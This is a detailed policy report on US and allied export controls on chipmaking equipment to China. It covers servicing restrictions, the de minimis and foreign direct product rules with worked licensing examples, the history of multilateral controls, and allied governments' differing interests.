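Losing service can hurt a fab even if its machines keep running. For example, if a lithography machine normally runs 90% of the time but only 70% without the manufacturer's parts and engineers, its output falls by about 22%, before counting any extra defective chips. If lithography is the slowest step on the line, the fab's output falls by the same proportion.

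After BIS restricted servicing by US persons, US companies stopped all on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs, but their competitors in allied countries mostly did not. McGuire testified that allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei fabs, and that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. In his view, banning such help would gradually degrade China's existing 7 nm production, which a ban on new sales would leave intact.

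This is plausible but untested. The evidence from SMIC South, China's most advanced fab, is mixed. McGuire says that the fab has kept running and improved its yields despite being completely cut off from US technology, and credits allied machines and maintenance. But if SMIC South still uses American machines that it bought earlier, its engineers have presumably learnt to maintain some of them without the manufacturer. They might find lithography machines much harder to maintain, since ASML has few substitutes.

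McGuire proposed that BIS cover servicing by foreign engineers under General Prohibition 10, an existing provision that restricts dealings with goods involved in export violations. BIS would issue guidance that advanced Chinese fabs had probably obtained equipment illegally or were likely to use it illegally, and would then require a licence to service anything installed there. The House members preferred to start with diplomacy and asked the administration to seek countrywide limits on allied servicing "to the extent feasible". The pending MATCH Act also has a clause on servicing.

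### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC has an older-generation fab in Nanjing. The October 2022 controls would have required licences for much of the US equipment these plants use if the plants had not received special permission. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver in 2022 and replaced it a year later with validated end-user status, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). BIS said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruption to supply chains. TSMC's Nanjing plant had the same status.

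The Commerce Department came to see validated end-user status as a "Biden-era loophole". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew the status from Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian plant, effective 31 December 2025. BIS still listed the Dalian plant under the name of its former owner, Intel. It expected the withdrawals to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC also lost its status.

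BIS granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, which let their plants in China keep receiving chipmaking tools, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC also received an annual licence and said its suppliers would not need individual licences to deliver to Nanjing, according to Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*.

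Day to day, this is close to the old arrangement, but the annual licences limit quantities and expire, as AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) explains, so the companies have to reapply to the US government every year. The Commerce Department also announced in August 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades. Samsung and SK Hynix have still been spending more on equipment to upgrade their Chinese flash-memory lines, and plan to continue through 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*.

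SK Hynix's attempt to expand in Dalian tested this policy. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash-memory plants in New York State, and wanted approval to send more US equipment to Dalian so that higher production there could help pay for them. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026. Some officials seemed eager for the investment, but Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, maintained that the United States did not want more American tools to go to China for upgrades or extra capacity. The department never formally refused the licence.

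Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December while still waiting for the licences, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The licensing delay was probably not the only cause, because the market for flash memory was also weakening. In November the company was still negotiating a separate 2027 licence for the equipment it needs just to maintain the Dalian plant.

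### Naming buyers or covering the whole country

All these rules require someone to establish who will use a machine and for what. Critics of the current system want more countrywide controls because those apply regardless of the user or purpose.

The House members focused on checks after delivery. According to their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gregory W. Meeks, US officials need advance permission from Chinese authorities to visit a site and may wait weeks or months for it, and Chinese security personnel escort them during the visit. While the officials wait, a company could move a machine or use it to make something else. The members concluded that controls on particular buyers "cannot substitute for countrywide restrictions" on the most critical tools.

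McGuire made a similar argument, citing a congressional investigation. It found that five fabs now under comprehensive US controls, including SMIC Beijing and the memory maker YMTC, were among the top 30 customers of every major US, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. These sales were not necessarily illegal, since some may have come before the restrictions or involved machines that the rules allowed.

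McGuire suggested two ways to broaden the controls. BIS could apply countrywide rules to everything in entries 3B993 and 3B994, including the older immersion DUV machines that it now restricts by user and use. It could also restrict every tool that handles 300 mm wafers. This rule would be simple, and it would leave few gaps because advanced fabs use only that size. But most fabs that make chips of the 90 nm generation or newer use 300 mm tools, so the rule would also stop much of the ordinary trade.

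The three largest US toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and every major toolmaker earned roughly 40% of its revenue there. They argue that a countrywide ban would sacrifice legitimate sales of tools for mature chips, and the research those sales fund, to stop a smaller number of harmful sales. Foreign competitors could take over the business if their governments did not impose similar rules.

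The industry has also objected to rules based on use. *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, described the first round of controls as novel, complex and unilateral, and drew attention to those on US persons and unlisted items. With a countrywide list, exporters would not have to investigate each customer, but they would lose more sales.

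McGuire sees a 300 mm rule's effect on mature chips as a benefit, because forecasts put China's share of mature-chip production at 47% by 2027, up from 34% in 2023, and McGuire fears that other countries will come to depend on China for these chips. The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of the controls. The loss of mature-chip sales is a drawback if the aim is only to limit AI processors and other advanced chips, but an intended effect if the aim is also to contain China's chip industry as a whole.

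The evidence supports the industry's warning about the US acting alone. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US companies could not freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. McGuire proposes making the allies match the US rules, which would protect American market share but not the toolmakers' combined sales.

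If the aim is to limit AI chips, the case for countrywide controls is strongest for immersion lithography machines. SMIC relies on them for its 7 nm chips, China cannot yet replace them, and inspectors cannot reliably check where they end up. The case is much weaker for tools that Chinese companies already make well enough for older chips, because a ban would give those companies new customers. Consistent with this distinction, the House members asked for countrywide controls only on equipment and parts that China cannot produce itself.

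## How US rules reach machines made abroad

A seller needs a US licence only for items that are "subject to the EAR", meaning under US jurisdiction. These include all goods in the United States and all US-origin goods anywhere. A machine built abroad is also covered under the de minimis rule if it contains enough controlled American content, or under the foreign direct product rule if American technology, software or equipment was used in a specified way to make it or its components. Whether a covered machine needs a licence depends on the machine, its route and the buyer.

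### Counting American content

The de minimis rule compares two values:

US share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished machine × 100

For most destinations, including China, the machine falls under US jurisdiction if the share exceeds 25%. The limit is 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to a webinar by the ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for chip-design software companies.

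Many American parts do not count, because the seller includes a part only if it would need a licence to go to the same country on its own. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sellers should ignore licence requirements that depend on the buyer or the use, so the total is the same for SMIC as for a maker of car chips. American know-how used to design the machine does not count either. For certain sanctioned countries, even parts that appear on no control list count, according to the bureau's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*.

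Suppose a foreign company sells an etching machine to China for $4 million. The machine contains $1.4 million of American parts, of which $800,000 worth would need a licence if shipped to China on their own. The controlled US share is therefore 20%, and the machine stays outside US jurisdiction by this route. If the company adds a controlled American component worth $300,000 and keeps the price the same, the share rises to 27.5% and the whole machine comes under US jurisdiction.

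BIS has set the limit at zero for some chipmaking equipment. It first did this in October 2023, for certain immersion lithography machines that would be used to make advanced logic chips. The zero limit now applies to the less advanced band, in entry 3B993, unless the country that first exported the machine has put such equipment on its own control list. Japan had already done so in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024. The Dutch change ended this basis for US control over ASML's older immersion machines after less than a year.

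In December 2024 BIS set a zero limit for foreign chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin chip from specified categories of the control list. For machines under countrywide control, the limit applies to shipments to China and the other restricted destinations, with exemptions for some exporting countries. For most other chipmaking equipment, it applies when the buyer is one of certain listed companies or an advanced fab. A single $5 chip, about 0.0001% of the value of a $4 million machine, can be enough to bring the machine under US jurisdiction.

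### Tracing American technology

The de minimis rule does not cover a machine with no American parts, however much its maker relied on American technology. The foreign direct product rule covers such a machine if it meets two tests. The product test concerns how the machine was made, and the second test concerns where it is going or who will receive it.

A chipmaking machine can pass the product test in any of three ways:

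- The machine is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- The factory that made it, or a piece of equipment essential to production there, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.
- The machine contains a component that came from such a factory or piece of equipment.

BIS used the second of these in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips for Huawei on American machines. It added the third in December 2024. For example, suppose a fab in Taiwan uses an American deposition machine to make a simple controller chip, and a Malaysian company puts the chip in an etching machine. The etching machine meets the product test even though it contains no American part.

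The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change because Chinese companies were still buying machines that foreign factories had made with US technology, or that needed chips made with it. According to CSIS, US toolmakers had also greatly expanded their manufacturing abroad over the previous five years so they could keep shipping to China without breaking the letter of the law.

Almost every modern chipmaking machine meets the new test because it contains chips. BIS examined supply-chain data and found that American tools, or foreign tools derived from American technology, are so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip was made with at least one. Production includes testing and packaging as well as work on the wafer, so a single American-designed tester at the end of the line would be enough to meet the test. BIS therefore treats any chip in a machine as a "red flag" that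 the seller must resolve before going ahead. A seller could in theory show that every chip in its machine came from factories free of such tools, but it would need detailed information from all its chip suppliers. CSIS concluded that the rule could conceivably cover every company's chipmaking machines.

BIS limits this reach through the second test. It wrote two versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment:

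| | Countrywide version | Footnote 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Those under countrywide control, such as EUV and newer immersion DUV machines | Most other chipmaking equipment, including ordinary machines in 3B991 and 3B992 |
| Destination or buyer | Anyone in China, Macau or another restricted destination | Entity List companies with the Footnote 5 designation, and some advanced fabs |

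The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially gave the Footnote 5 designation to nine new Entity List entries and seven existing ones, according to Morgan Lewis. By August 2026 BIS had extended its jurisdiction to machines for unlisted companies at Chinese facilities that produce advanced logic or DRAM chips, but not at facilities that make only flash memory. If the suspended Affiliates Rule returns, the Footnote 5 rule will also cover designated companies' foreign affiliates, even if the affiliates' other listed owners don't have the designation.

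### A worked example

A Malaysian company assembles an ordinary etching machine, of the kind listed in entry 3B991, at its factory in Penang. The machine has no American parts, and its controller chips come from Taiwan. The buyer is a Chinese fab with a Footnote 5 designation.

The company first calculates the US share, which is zero. The machine contains no US-origin chip, so the zero-limit rule does not apply either, and the de minimis route gives the United States no jurisdiction. Under the foreign direct product rule, the company must presume that the machine passes the product test, because it belongs to one of the covered entries and contains chips. The machine also passes the buyer test, because the company knows that the fab has the designation. The machine is therefore subject to the EAR.

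The last step is to find out whether this sale needs a licence. Under terms the Bureau of Industry and Security set in December 2024, that depends on the country the machine leaves from and on where the seller or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Malaysia has no exemption on either count, so the company needs a licence.

The table changes one fact at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

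| Change | Licence needed under these rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Neither the exporting country nor the seller's home country is exempt |
| The machine leaves from South Korea | No | From South Korea, the requirement covers only 3B993 machines that Seoul does not control equivalently |
| The machine leaves from Japan | No | Japan is exempt |
| The seller's parent is Japanese, but the machine still leaves from Malaysia | No | For such sellers the requirement covers only 3B993 machines |
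| The seller's parent is American | Yes | The United States is not on its own list of exempt countries |
| The buyer is on the Entity List with no footnote and makes only older chips | No | The machine fails the buyer test |
| The buyer is an unlisted maker of car chips | No | The machine fails the buyer test |
| One controller chip is of US origin and in a specified control category | Yes | The zero de minimis limit now gives jurisdiction as well |
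| The seller proves that no chip came from American-derived tools | No | The machine fails the product test, if its own production also involved no such tools or technology |
| The machine is an advanced etcher under countrywide control | Yes, for any buyer in China | The countrywide version applies, and Malaysia is not exempt |

American companies cannot avoid the rule by moving assembly to Malaysia, but Japanese companies still have some freedom to sell ordinary machines from there. In CSIS's view, the new rule leaves no doubt that US controls apply when an American company builds a machine in Malaysia and sells it through a local distributor. Applied Materials' 2026 settlement also involved foreign assembly.

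Even when the Malaysian company needs a licence, it may get one. BIS reviews the application case by case if a foreign machine that performs the same function is available without such a licence, unless the fab's entry specifies a stricter policy. The company could cite a comparable machine that a Japanese competitor ships from Japan.

On paper, the Footnote 5 version also covers a Chinese toolmaker that sells its own machine to a designated fab in the same city. CSIS notes that Washington does not expect to enforce the rule successfully against Chinese companies inside China. In practice, the rule affects American companies and those in allied countries, which have far more to lose from US penalties.

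### Exemptions as a bargaining tool

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* exempts 33 countries from certain licence requirements for chipmaking equipment. They include Japan, Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and most other European countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, though all matter to the equipment industry.

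For machines under countrywide control, the exemption applies to exports by a company located in one of the 33 countries, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted destination. Under this rule, ASML can therefore ship from the Netherlands subject only to Dutch law, but it would need a US licence to send the same machine to China from a factory in Malaysia. This makes it less attractive for ASML to leave the Netherlands, as it threatened to do in early 2024, because US controls would follow it.

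A country outside the 33 can get the same treatment by adopting equivalent controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines as listing the same item and applying the same policy to licence applications. A government that listed every machine but approved most sales to China would not meet this standard. The 33 countries do not have to meet it. BIS chose them because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the legal power to control the key machines, whether or not they currently use that power as Washington would like.

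The exemption gives the United States leverage over countries both on and off the list. A country off the list can replace US licensing with its own by tightening its rules. BIS could also remove a country from the list, which would put its companies' exports under US licensing unless its own controls counted as equivalent. The pending MATCH Act, which has drawn Dutch objections, would put allies under more direct pressure.

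It is less clear that the offer works. Officials told CSIS they hoped the exemption would encourage South Korea to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. But CSIS pointed out that Seoul might prefer not to adopt its own controls. If South Korean companies stop selling certain machines to China because of American law, their government can tell Beijing that it did not make the decision. Adopting controls would remove that excuse and might invite Chinese retaliation.

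No allied government has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. If a Japanese toolmaker builds an advanced machine at a plant in a third country, the US rule can cover the sale even where Japan's export rules do not.

### The legal objection and the American reply

International law generally allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere. When a Malaysian company sells a Malaysian-built machine to a Chinese buyer, the sale takes place outside the US and neither party is American. Critics call US rules on such sales "extraterritorial" and argue that Malaysia should decide whether to allow them.

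The Bureau of Industry and Security replies that it already restricts these machines when they come from the United States, so it should also restrict foreign versions that are made with US technology or depend on a component that couldn't have been made without it. It also says the Export Control Reform Act was meant to cover the products of US technology as well as the technology itself. That may settle the question under US law, but Congress cannot decide by statute how far international law lets it regulate foreigners.

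The argument from origin is most persuasive when the foreign company has agreed to the terms. An older version of the foreign direct product rule covers products made with US technology that normally requires the recipient to give a written assurance about re-export. A company that gives this assurance to get American blueprints has little basis to object when the US government enforces it. But a Malaysian toolmaker that buys a controller chip from a distributor has promised nothing and may not know which machines made the chip. US technology did contribute to its tool, but several transactions before the tool was sold.

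The United States could also appeal to the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security. As a basis for jurisdiction, this fits BIS's stated reasons better than the origin of a controller chip does. However, states have traditionally used the principle against direct threats such as espionage and counterfeit currency, and it is debatable whether an ordinary etching machine counts as one.

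BIS's rules offer little help to a company facing conflicting US and foreign requirements. Under those rules, complying with either country's law does not excuse a violation of the other's.

### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States made a similar claim against its allies during the Cold War. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors for the pipeline, and several relied on designs or parts from General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences, even for contracts they had already signed.

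The European Community protested that the measures violated international law and that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid affected companies from complying. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors. The United States responded by cutting off several European suppliers from American oil and gas equipment and technology.

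A Dutch court also rejected the American claim in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland*, and ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union. The court treated the subsidiary as a Dutch company and found that neither American security nor the effects of the sale on the United States justified the ban.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, five months after extending them, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline. The dispute produced no binding international ruling, but it showed that the US claim is weak when allied governments order their companies to ignore it.

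The current rules avoid much of that confrontation. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are among the 33 exempt countries. BIS will also consider contracts signed before 18 October 2023 when it reviews applications for machines under countrywide control, whereas the 1982 ban disrupted existing deals. European governments wanted the pipeline in 1982, but the Netherlands and Japan have now chosen to restrict some of the same machines as the United States. If the United States withdrew the Dutch exemption to force a policy on the Netherlands, the situation would look much more like 1982.

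### Counter-measures in the EU and China

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws and lets them recover damages from anyone who causes them losses by applying those laws. It covers only the laws listed in its annex, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. As of early 2026 the EU had not added the US chip rules. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. A US threat to withdraw the Dutch exemption could plausibly qualify. The EU had not used the instrument by early 2026, and the exemption gives it little reason to do so over chipmaking equipment.

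China has been more active, with at least five laws since 2020 that created economic security tools, according to the CSIS review. Some of these tools closely resemble American ones. Rules from 2021 allow China's commerce ministry to forbid Chinese companies and citizens to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial, and those who suffer losses can sue. The ministry had issued no such public order by the end of 2025.

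Beijing has made more use of its Unreliable Entity List, which can bar foreign companies from trading with China or investing there. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a research firm known for taking apart Huawei's chips. The same month it announced its own de minimis rule, under which some foreign products would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of the deal that put the Affiliates Rule on hold.

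## Coordination among supplier countries

The United States exempts Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries from some of its rules on foreign-made machines, so it relies on their governments to restrict what their companies sell. One country's control is enough only when no other country makes an adequate substitute. That is true of EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, but not of most etching, deposition and cleaning machines, because American and Japanese companies make competing models.

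Suppose an American and a Japanese company each sell a Chinese fab ten etching machines a year at $5 million apiece. If only the United States bans these sales and the Japanese company can expand production, the fab still gets 20 machines a year. The fab may lose some time adapting its process to the additional Japanese machines, but the ban mainly moves $50 million in annual sales from the American company to the Japanese one. If both governments ban the sales, the fab has to buy from China's own toolmakers or do without.

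Each government therefore has a commercial reason to let the others go first. In a collection of essays republished by The Republic of Agora (2023), CSIS warned that US companies could lose a great deal of revenue for "only a fleeting national security benefit" if other countries filled the gap. American officials knew of this risk when they imposed the controls alone in October 2022. According to CSIS, one told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

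### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Western governments also had to coordinate export controls during the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own law.

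The weakness of that arrangement became clear in the 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines for ship propellers, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg had supplied the computers that controlled them. US officials believed the machines helped Soviet submarines run more quietly. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) reports that investigators then learned that toolmakers in Britain, Italy, France and Germany had also worked with Kongsberg, from the early 1970s on, to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. A Japanese court fined Toshiba $15,000, at a time when the company had annual revenues of $17 billion.

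*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the growth of CoCom's control regime weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. It concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the current controls on China are similarly porous. Supplier countries have a stronger commercial incentive to defect today because China buys so much chipmaking equipment. But porous controls can still cause delay, and a modern lithography machine depends on its maker's parts and engineers far more than a milling machine did.

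CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Chipmaking equipment was already on the Cold War lists and remained controlled, according to IAPS. But Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom, because its more than 40 members, including Russia, agree on common lists but each decides whether to license a sale. Its founding document states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so it cannot serve as a coalition against China.

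Wassenaar is slow as well. Every member has to agree before an item is added to the control list, and members usually add items only once a year. CSIS found that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Conditions have been unfavourable since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the European Commission has complained that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

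Some members now work around Russia through an informal approach called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded governments agree on a control and each adds it to its national list. The invasion also led to the broader Global Export Control Coalition, which aligned the controls of 39 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Security Fact Sheet* (2024). The coalition formed to restrict exports to Russia. A war in Europe united its members, and most of them traded much less with Russia than with China.

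### The Dutch decision on EUV

For most of the 2010s the Dutch government let advanced chipmaking technology go to China. In July 2019 the Trump administration persuaded it to cancel the export licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence to make its case, according to CSIS's survey of allied law, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025).

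In an internal memo in October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also referred to an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important security partner.

This was close to the easiest case for coordination because the United States had to persuade only one government, and ASML had no foreign rival that could take the lost sales.

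### The 2023 understanding

The October 2022 controls covered many more kinds of machine, so the United States needed cooperation from Japan as well as the Netherlands. It had sought its allies' support for months but published the rules without it, according to The Diplomat (2023). Japanese officials began asking the country's companies which restrictions would be workable and waited to see what the European Union and South Korea would do.

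In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement on export controls for chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had yet to work out some details. The three governments did not publish a text. Each kept its own control list, licensing authority and legal justification, so there is no joint body to settle disputes or check compliance.

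The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their planned export controls in March 2023. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September, nine and eleven months after the American ones. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of these machines probably went to fabs that make only older chips, but announcing a control months before it takes effect gives buyers a reason to buy early.

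The three countries also review applications differently. The United States generally presumes that it will deny licenses for the most sensitive exports to China, while Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption. The Dutch government calls its policy "country-neutral" and judges each application by the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. A machine on all three countries' control lists can therefore be easier to export from one country than from another.

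The Netherlands has since extended its controls to older immersion machines, in 2024, and to some measuring equipment, in 2025. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, said the 2024 extension was "for reasons of security", because technological advances had made exports of these machines riskier. Beijing protested against the 2025 extension.

### What allied governments can legally do

Allied governments have fewer legal tools than BIS. CSIS compared their powers in March 2025 and found that all of them could still add chipmaking machines to a national control list without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands did so under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

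The differences are much larger for the other US tools.

| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List machines outside Wassenaar | Yes | Yes, under Article 9 | Yes, under the 1949 act | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Yes, through the Entity List | No, except through EU sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Yes, but with narrower powers than BIS |
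| Restrict unlisted goods because of their use | Yes, including for advanced chips | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses and cyber-surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Restrict help from citizens and companies | Yes, including for advanced chips | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction, though other laws restrict some help to China |
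| Control foreign-made products of national technology | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No | No | No |

Allies cannot simply copy the text of the US controls. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts US persons from helping advanced Chinese fabs under an existing power over support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS made the novel judgment that helping these fabs could count as such support. Allied governments do not interpret their own laws this way, so they would have to either adopt the American reading, which their courts might reject, or pass new legislation.

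Without a foreign direct product rule, companies may be able to avoid export controls by moving production abroad. Japan had no such rule when, in July 2019, it began requiring individual licences to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal, but it defeated much of the licensing requirement's purpose. Toolmakers would find it harder to move production of complex machines, though they could move final assembly.

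As of March 2025, CSIS knew of no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations.

The law only partly explains the allies' caution. Japan and the Netherlands already had the powers they used in 2023, so they could have acted earlier. CSIS concluded that willingness to act and the capacity to enforce controls matter too. Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, has argued since 2022 for a new regime among a smaller group of countries. He has also urged the allies to give themselves the legal powers and resources to take part. Such a regime could leave Russia out, but it would still depend on governments agreeing that China's chip industry is a common threat.

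### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

South Korea was not part of the 2023 understanding. Its toolmakers are smaller than the American, Dutch and Japanese leaders, but some are strong in particular chipmaking steps. Hanmi Semiconductor, for example, makes machines that bond stacked memory chips into HBM. South Korea has a powerful law against leaks of industrial technology. According to a Semiconductor Industry Association report cited by CSIS, the government has often used it to stop transfers to China that would hurt Korean companies' competitiveness, even when those transfers had no direct link to weapons.

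South Korea is willing to restrict trade when its own industry benefits. It has less reason to adopt controls that would burden Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China, or that would lead China to blame it instead of the United States for the restrictions.

Taiwan is more important as a maker of chips than of chipmaking equipment. It is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies the multilateral control lists. Laws separate from its export controls also restrict its citizens and companies from supporting China's chip industry. CSIS considers Taiwan a partial exception to the finding that no ally has countrywide controls on advanced chipmaking in China. Taiwan has both commercial and security reasons to restrict China's chip industry, since Chinese fabs compete with its largest industry and China claims the island as its territory.

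Germany sells few complete machines for advanced chips, but ASML could not build its lithography machines without German parts. Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser that turns droplets of tin into a source of EUV light. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton make the lasers for immersion DUV machines.

When these parts go into a machine that ASML ships from the Netherlands, the Dutch licence covers the whole machine. The parts makers' own governments matter when a part goes straight to China, either as a spare or for a Chinese company trying to build its own lithography machine. Control over Zeiss's optics is especially valuable because no other company supplies equivalent ones for EUV. The United States and Japan must both act to control DUV lasers, because a buyer refused by one supplier could try the other.

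German policy long assumed that trade would make authoritarian states more open, an idea known as *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and China's support for Russia, undermined that belief. Germany published a more cautious China strategy in July 2023 and has used national controls beyond the common EU list. But its large export industry could suffer if China retaliated.

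### The remaining gaps

Wolf told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the understanding left out three important parts of the US system. Japan and the Netherlands would not restrict their citizens' work at advanced Chinese fabs, restrict sales to named buyers as the US Entity List does, or control supplies to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore keep exporting goods and services that their American competitors could not.

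A Japanese company can sell an unlisted cleaning machine to a Chinese fab that an American company may not supply, and Japan's exemptions from the US foreign direct product rule cover many such sales. Allied rules are better at restricting machines that meet a technical description than at keeping ordinary machines from dangerous users.

The position on servicing is less clear. According to CSIS, the Dutch government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines already in China and supply their spare parts. McGuire, however, testified that allied staff were still working at SMIC and Huawei fabs. Both accounts could be true, because controls on goods, software and technology can stop a listed part or program without stopping an engineer from doing other work on the machine.

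The gaps have moved restricted fabs' purchases towards ASML and Tokyo Electron, as McGuire's revenue figures showed. Yet the three largest US toolmakers increased their revenue in China faster than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS, which used estimates for 2024. CSIS thinks this is most likely because Chinese companies bought machines early, expecting tighter controls. The market grew enough that American companies could lose some customers and still sell more overall, but they cannot count on that once the stockpiling ends.

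### What each government wants

The US government wants to slow China's production of advanced chips without losing American companies' business to foreign rivals. Bringing allies' export controls closer to its own serves both aims, so allies find it hard to tell a security request from a commercial one. When American officials ask Japan to stop selling a cleaning machine to China, they may be closing a real gap in the controls, but they are also helping an American competitor that has already lost the sale.

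Japan's government presented its 2023 rules as a way to keep civilian technology out of military use. It also has a broad equipment industry to protect. Japanese companies compete with American ones in many product lines, so when Japan matches the US rules, it loses sales it would gain by moving more slowly.

The Netherlands accepts the security case for restricting advanced machines but objects to further American demands. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that opposing the pending MATCH Act was "a matter of national interest", according to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The government fears the bill would damage the Dutch economy, sovereignty and security. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all if the bill passed.

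The less advanced machines that the bill targets account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch cabinet argues that existing restrictions are sufficient and that a full ban would do more harm than good. Gore-Langton also warns that stopping maintenance in China could disrupt much of the world's chip supply, including ordinary chips for carmakers. This is a serious objection to cutting off all Chinese fabs, but not to a narrower ban on servicing the advanced ones.

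All these governments also have to consider retaliation. As the Netherlands moved closer to the US position, China's ambassador there warned that China "won't just swallow this".

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the early members. The Netherlands attended the launch but waited until June 2026 to sign so that it could join alongside its European partners. The European Commission signed the same day. Germany and Greece joined the same month, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

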